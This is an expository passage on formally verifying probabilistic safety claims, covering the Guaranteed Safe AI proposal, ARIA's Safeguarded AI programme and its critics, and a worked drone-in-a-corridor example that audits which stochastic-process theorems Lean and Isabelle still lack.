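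Brownian motion has no jumps, so models with sudden inflows need a more general theory. Coelho's results on processes with jumps assume such a process instead of constructing one. Degenne's team is working towards integrals with respect to semimartingales, which may jump. A semimartingale is the sum of a local martingale and a process with finite total variation. The team plans to replace the t in the Itô isometry with the quadratic variation of the local martingale. To construct the quadratic variation, they need the Doob–Meyer theorem, the continuous-time counterpart of Doob's decomposition, and in January 2026 they had barely started on that theorem. In November the BrownianMotion package still contained some uses of `sorry`, but according to Coelho's audit, none of the results the finance library cites depends on them.

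## Writing down a stochastic world model and finding what is missing

The continuous buffer has one source of noise and exactly known parameters, whereas a real machine has several sources of noise and some parameters that its engineers know only roughly. Any safety proof for such a machine is relative to a world model, a mathematical description of a system and its surroundings that determines the probabilities of outcomes. Some researchers want developers to provide such a proof before deploying powerful AI systems.

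### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes systems with three components. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces either a proof that the AI satisfies the specification or a bound on the probability that it violates it. For the buffer, the world model is the trajectory measure, the specification is `FillsRarely`, and the verifier's output is a proof accepted by the core checker.

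Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence, because testers can miss serious failures and conditions can change afterward. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the collapse rate below 0.4% per decade.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0, no model at all, to level 5, where the proof covers every possible world. A black-box simulator is at level 1, and a probabilistic model that experts have fully audited is at level 3. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics, meaning that it is simpler but still includes everything those laws allow. For example, a model that rounds positions to the nearest metre must allow every move between rounded positions that the real object could make.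 One system can combine several levels.

The model should also handle both Bayesian uncertainty, where the modeller assigns probabilities to the possibilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where there are no probabilities to assign, so the proof has to cover every possibility. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behavior as Knightian uncertainty.

They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This does not quite follow, because a planner mostly needs to be right about what usually happens, while a bound of one in a million depends on rare events.

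### Safeguarded AI since 2024

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a £59 million program, Safeguarded AI, to build tools for such proofs. Dalrymple was the program's first director. The original plan was to show that AI could work in safety-critical areas behind a "gatekeeper", which would let only verified outputs through.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the program that would have developed specialized AI for this work. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that general models were improving so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for the specialized AI went to the toolkit instead. Nora Ammann now directs the program, which is due to end in late 2027. Her *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the current plan, says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers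 has become less likely.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA has dropped a planned second call for projects on physical systems and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. The toolkit is still intended to cover physical systems. Ammann wants a common modelling language for continuous states, random and nondeterministic behavior, and both kinds of uncertainty. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of such languages, which other teams will use to build models and proofs.

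### What the critics doubt

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules, and that nobody could collect accurate enough data about initial conditions. Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied under Dickson's post that physicists do know the laws that govern everyday phenomena, and that engineers can design systems to be verifiable. Another commenter answered that getting from fundamental laws to the behavior of something like water relies on experiments at every level. That seems right, and it also applies to a drone, whose engineers measure the thrust of a propeller instead of deriving it from particle physics.

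Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) gives the better answer that the model doesn't have to be exact. It can state that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature, and a proof that uses only this limit is valid whenever the limit holds. Martinez Suñe, who works on ARIA's program, adds that the approach does not promise a failure rate of zero, because the specification can allow a small probability of harm.

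In a comment on Ammann's reply, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, called it "risible" to claim that sound models can be tight enough to prove anything useful. He also complained that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but to general AI when they discuss importance. Ammann partly agrees. She does not consider the approach promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular people do, but recommends it for areas such as electrical grids and supply chains.

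Monitoring can help even when a system has a guarantee, although Hatfield-Dodds sees no point in it. The guarantee is relative to the model, and a monitor can detect when the data stop fitting the model, which helps only if there is still time to react.

A commenter on Dickson's post accepts that a proof can show software behaves as intended, but doubts that anyone can write a specification that rules out unforeseen harm to other systems. This problem is much smaller for a machine with a narrow task.

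### A drone in a corridor

Suppose a small drone, steered by a neural network, must stay inside a corridor for one hour with a failure probability below one in a million. Gusts push it around, and a motor can fail suddenly. Its sensors are noisy, and its engineers know the wind parameters only within ranges. Other aircraft, whose behavior follows no known distribution, can force it to swerve.

The claim is easy to write in Lean once the model exists:

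```
∀ θ ∈ Θ, ∀ s : Strategy,                  -- For all wind parameters in the ranges

--   and all behavior of other aircraft,
  P θ s {ω | ∃ t ≤ 1, X t ω ∉ corridor}   -- "the drone is outside the corridor at
    < 1 / 1000000                         --   some time in the first hour" has

--   probability below one in a million.
```

Most of the work is defining `P θ s`, the trajectory measure for one choice of wind parameters and one strategy of the other aircraft.

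### Gusts and motor failures in one process

The gusts can follow a stochastic differential equation. A motor failure is a jump that occurs at a rate λ and switches the drone from "all motors working" to "one motor out". The drone then obeys different equations. A system that mixes continuous motion with random jumps in this way is called a stochastic hybrid system.

In a proof, we would follow the drone until the failure and then start afresh from its state at that moment. The Markov property lets us restart at a fixed time, but the failure comes at a random time. The strong Markov property also lets us restart at stopping times, and it is a strictly stronger condition. Suppose the rule is that a process moves like a Brownian motion from every point except 0, and that from 0 it never moves. A Brownian motion that starts at 1 has the Markov property for this rule, because at any fixed time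 it is almost surely not at 0. But it almost surely reaches 0 at some random time and keeps moving, contrary to the rule, so it does not have the strong Markov property.

In Isabelle, Hölzl proved the strong Markov property for discrete-time processes on any measurable state space, and the ordinary Markov property for continuous-time chains. *Markov chains revisited* (2020) proves the strong property for continuous-time chains on paper. The drone model would need the strong property for a process that also moves continuously. If λ is constant, the failure time is independent of the wind, so one can avoid this requirement by drawing the failure time first and using kernels to join the two parts of the flight. This is harder if strong gusts make failures more likely.

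To bound the risk, one can again use LV, the average rate at which a certificate V rises. The operator L is called the generator, and with jumps it has an extra term:

LV(x) = (average rise of V through continuous motion) + λ · (average of V just after a failure − V(x)).

Dynkin's formula states that, for suitable V and a bounded stopping time τ,

E[V(X_τ)] = V(x₀) + E[∫ LV(X_s) ds], with the integral from 0 to τ.

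Let V be nonnegative everywhere and at least 1 outside the corridor, and let τ be the time when the drone leaves the corridor or one hour, whichever comes first. Then the left-hand side is at least the risk. If LV never exceeds c per hour, the risk is at most V(x₀) + c.

For example, suppose λ is 0.00005 per hour and V averages at most 0.01 just after a failure. The jump term then adds at most 0.5 in a million per hour. If the continuous motion adds at most 0.2 in a million and V(x₀) is also 0.2 in a million, the total is at most 0.9 in a million, which proves the claim.

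Dynkin's formula does not appear to be formalized in Lean. Since V depends on at least the drone's position, its velocity and the wind, the proof would also need a general Itô formula in several variables and a construction of processes with jumps. Coelho's library still lacks both.

### Noisy sensors

The drone's true state is hidden, and the controller sees only readings that depend on it. In discrete time this is a hidden Markov model. One kernel moves the hidden state, and another gives the distribution of the reading in each state. A filter calculates the conditional distribution of the present state given all readings so far. If there are finitely many states, π(x) is the old probability of state x, and g(x′, z) is the probability of reading z in state x′, the new probability of x′ is proportional to

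g(x′, z) · Σ π(x) κ(x)(x′), summed over x.

The sum moves the old distribution forward by one tick, and the factor g takes the new reading into account.

Suppose one motor in 1,000 is worn. Each second, a vibration alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if the motor is worn and 0.01 if it is not, independently of earlier seconds. The probability that the motor is worn is 8.3% after one alarm and 89% after two in a row.

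Any particular reading, such as a position, usually has probability 0, so the general filter needs regular conditional distributions. Degenne formalized the disintegration theorem, which provides them, for Mathlib's kernels. Murjani and Patel proved in Lean that the probability of a hidden hypothesis, updated after each observation, satisfies the conditions of Doob's convergence theorem. Their hypothesis never changes, but the drone's state does. The filter for changing states does not appear to have been formalized, nor does the Kalman filter, its special case for linear systems with normally distributed noise.

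The drone's safety proof may not need a theorem about filters, because the program that estimates the position is part of the controller, whatever method it uses. The true state and the program's memory together form an ordinary Markov process, and a certificate can be a function of both. A bad estimator makes the certificate hard to find but does not invalidate a correct proof. Filter theorems are needed when the claim is about a conditional probability, such as the risk given the latest readings.

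### Unknown parameters and unpredictable aircraft

The wind has a set of possible distributions instead of a single one. The theory of such sets is called imprecise probability. The upper probability of an event is the largest probability that any distribution in the set gives it. Suppose each gust pushes the drone left or right, and the probability of "left" can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Then "left" and "right" both have upper probability 0.9. These add up to 1.8 rather than 1, so upper probability is not a measure, and Mathlib's theorems about measures don't apply to it directly. They do apply to each distribution in the set, which is why the Lean claim begins with "for all θ".

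The risk depends on whether the unknown parameter can change during the flight. Suppose the drone fails only if a gust to the left is followed by one to the right. If p is unknown but fixed, the risk is p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. If p can change between gusts, the risk can reach 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The Lean claim covers changing winds only if θ describes the wind over the whole hour. A single certificate V covers both cases if it does not rise on average under any distribution in the set.

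The model assigns no distribution to the other aircraft's behavior, so the proof treats them like the operator in a decision process and covers every strategy. A strategy can be random and depend on everything that has happened, but not on future gusts. Hölzl's decision processes in Isabelle seem to be the nearest formalized theory, but they require discrete states. In Lean, one can use `traj` to build a discrete-time process with continuous states for each strategy, and then apply the certificate argument.

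If the model lets other aircraft do anything, one of them can chase the drone out of the corridor, and the only valid bound is 100%. The modeller has to restrict them, for instance by assuming that they fly no faster than 30 metres per second and never come within 200 metres of the drone. Whether Hatfield-Dodds is right about useless models in a particular case depends on these restrictions, which must be strong enough to give a useful bound but still true of the real aircraft.

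### The learned controller

One can check a certificate for the neural network cell by cell, as described earlier. Ammann's reply to critics describes an alternative, the black-box simplex architecture. A monitor lets the network steer only while a simpler backup controller could still bring the drone back to safety. The monitor checks this about two steps ahead. The proof can then treat the network's commands as arbitrary, like the moves of the other aircraft, and only the monitor and the backup need detailed analysis. With random gusts, the backup succeeds only with high probability, so its failures still count towards the one in a million.

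### What happens between ticks

A discrete-time model is a natural choice for a controller that acts every 0.1 seconds, which gives 36,000 ticks in an hour. It needs no stochastic calculus, and all its foundations are in Mathlib. For simple models of the wind, it is exact at the ticks. For example, an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck wind with a standard deviation of 2 metres per second, whose correlation decays at a rate of 0.5 per second, keeps 95.1% of its value from one tick to the next and gains independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.62 metres per second. For nonlinear equations, the usual step-by-step approximation introduces an error, which also needs a proved bound.

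The drone could still leave the corridor and return between ticks. If a Brownian motion starts below some level, the probability that it reaches that level during a tick is exactly twice the probability that it ends the tick above it. This follows from the reflection principle, which is still an unproved assumption in Coelho's library.

A simpler argument uses a margin. If the drone never moves sideways faster than 5 metres per second, it can move at most 0.5 metres in a tick, so it is enough to prove that it is at least 0.5 metres inside the corridor at every tick. If a gust could push the drone faster than this, the proof must also include that risk. To keep the risk below 0.1 in a million for the hour, the probability of such a gust must be at most about 3 in a trillion per tick.

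### The audit

| Ingredient | Mathematical object | Theorem needed | Formalized? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gusts | stochastic differential equation | continuous solution; Itô's formula in several variables | partly, in Lean |
| Motor failure | jump process | existence; no explosion | chains in Isabelle, with explosion left to the user |
| Both together | stochastic hybrid system | strong Markov property; Dynkin's formula | only the strong Markov property in discrete time, in Isabelle |
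| Noisy sensors | hidden Markov model | filter formula, or a certificate that includes the estimate | conditional distributions in Lean; apparently no filter |
| Wind ranges | set of distributions | one bound for the whole set | no general theory found; provable case by case in Lean |
| Other aircraft | strategies in a decision process | one bound for all strategies | discrete states in Isabelle |
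| Learned controller | measurable function from readings to commands | certificate inequality, or safety of monitor and backup | has to be proved for each controller |
| Ticks | discrete-time process | bound on movement between ticks | margin argument is elementary; reflection principle missing |

The missing theorems are standard mathematics, and AI agents have recently formalized much harder results, but stating these theorems with the right conditions is delicate. Many gaps of this kind remain. StochBench is a collection of 450 graduate problems on random processes in Lean, and according to Coelho, 336 of them include required properties as hypotheses.

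### Theorems that exist but do not fit together

Some theorems missing from one proof assistant have already been proved in another. The drone model needs continuous-time Markov chains, which are in Isabelle, and the Itô integral, which is in Lean, but neither system has both.

The same problem can occur within one system. *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models* (Hartmanns and Modderman, 2026) formalizes Markov chains in Isabelle without a trajectory measure. It assigns probabilities directly to finite paths and sums those probabilities, which makes the proofs about accumulated rewards easier. To combine these results with Hölzl's, a user would first have to prove that the sums equal the probabilities under his trajectory measure.

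One solution is to redo the work in a single system. *Iris in Lean* describes porting a logic for probabilistic programs from Rocq to Lean. The port let the developers use Mathlib's measure theory to extend the logic to programs that draw random real numbers, which the Rocq version did not cover.

A quicker solution is to take the missing theorem as a hypothesis. *Iterated Graph Systems (I)* (2026), a paper on random walks, does this with results from the literature and states that Lean checks only that its conclusions follow from them. A small mistake in copying a theorem can make the hypothesis false. For example, the theorem about stopping a continuous-time martingale is false without its condition on the paths, so if a user left that condition out, Lean would accept a proof of any bound from it.

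### Facts that no library can supply

No theorem gives the failure rate of a motor. The drone's proof assumed 0.00005 failures per hour, or one in 20,000 hours, and this number enters the bound in direct proportion:

| Failure rate per hour | Contribution of motor failures | Bound on the total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 (assumed) | 0.5 in a million | 0.9 in a million |
| 0.0001 | 1 in a million | 1.4 in a million |
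| 0.0005 | 5 in a million | 5.4 in a million |

If the true rate is twice the assumed rate, the formal proof is still correct but does not establish the claim for this drone, and the core checker cannot detect that the rates differ.

Testing the motors enough takes many hours of flight. At a failure rate of 0.00005 per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in 60,000 hours is 5%. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that the rate is no higher therefore needs about 60,000 hours without a failure, or 25 days of nonstop flight by 100 drones. After only 1,000 hours without a failure, the same method gives an upper limit of 0.003 per hour. Motor failures could then contribute 30 in a million, 30 times the whole allowance.

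Even after 60,000 hours, a bound of one in a million rests on an estimate with only 95% confidence. A Bayesian can instead average the risk over the possible rates. If all rates were equally plausible beforehand, the average rate after n hours without a failure is 1/n, and 20,000 hours are enough to reduce the average contribution to 0.5 in a million. But this requires the engineer to assume a prior distribution for the rate, which no library can supply either.

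Independence is another assumption about the world. Suppose the drone has two navigation sensors, and each fails during the hour with probability 1 in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail with probability 1 in 100 million. If instead 1% of each sensor's failures come from a common cause that disables both, such as ice, the probability is about one in a million, which alone uses up the allowance.

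Dalrymple and colleagues account for errors in the model itself with a formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a specification that provably holds in the model holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The formula requires ε to bound the probability of an error at each step given no earlier error. For the drone's 36,000 ticks, an ε of one in a million allows a failure probability of about 3.5%. Keeping that probability below one in a million would require an ε below about 3 in 100 billion, which is too small for any flight test to establish.
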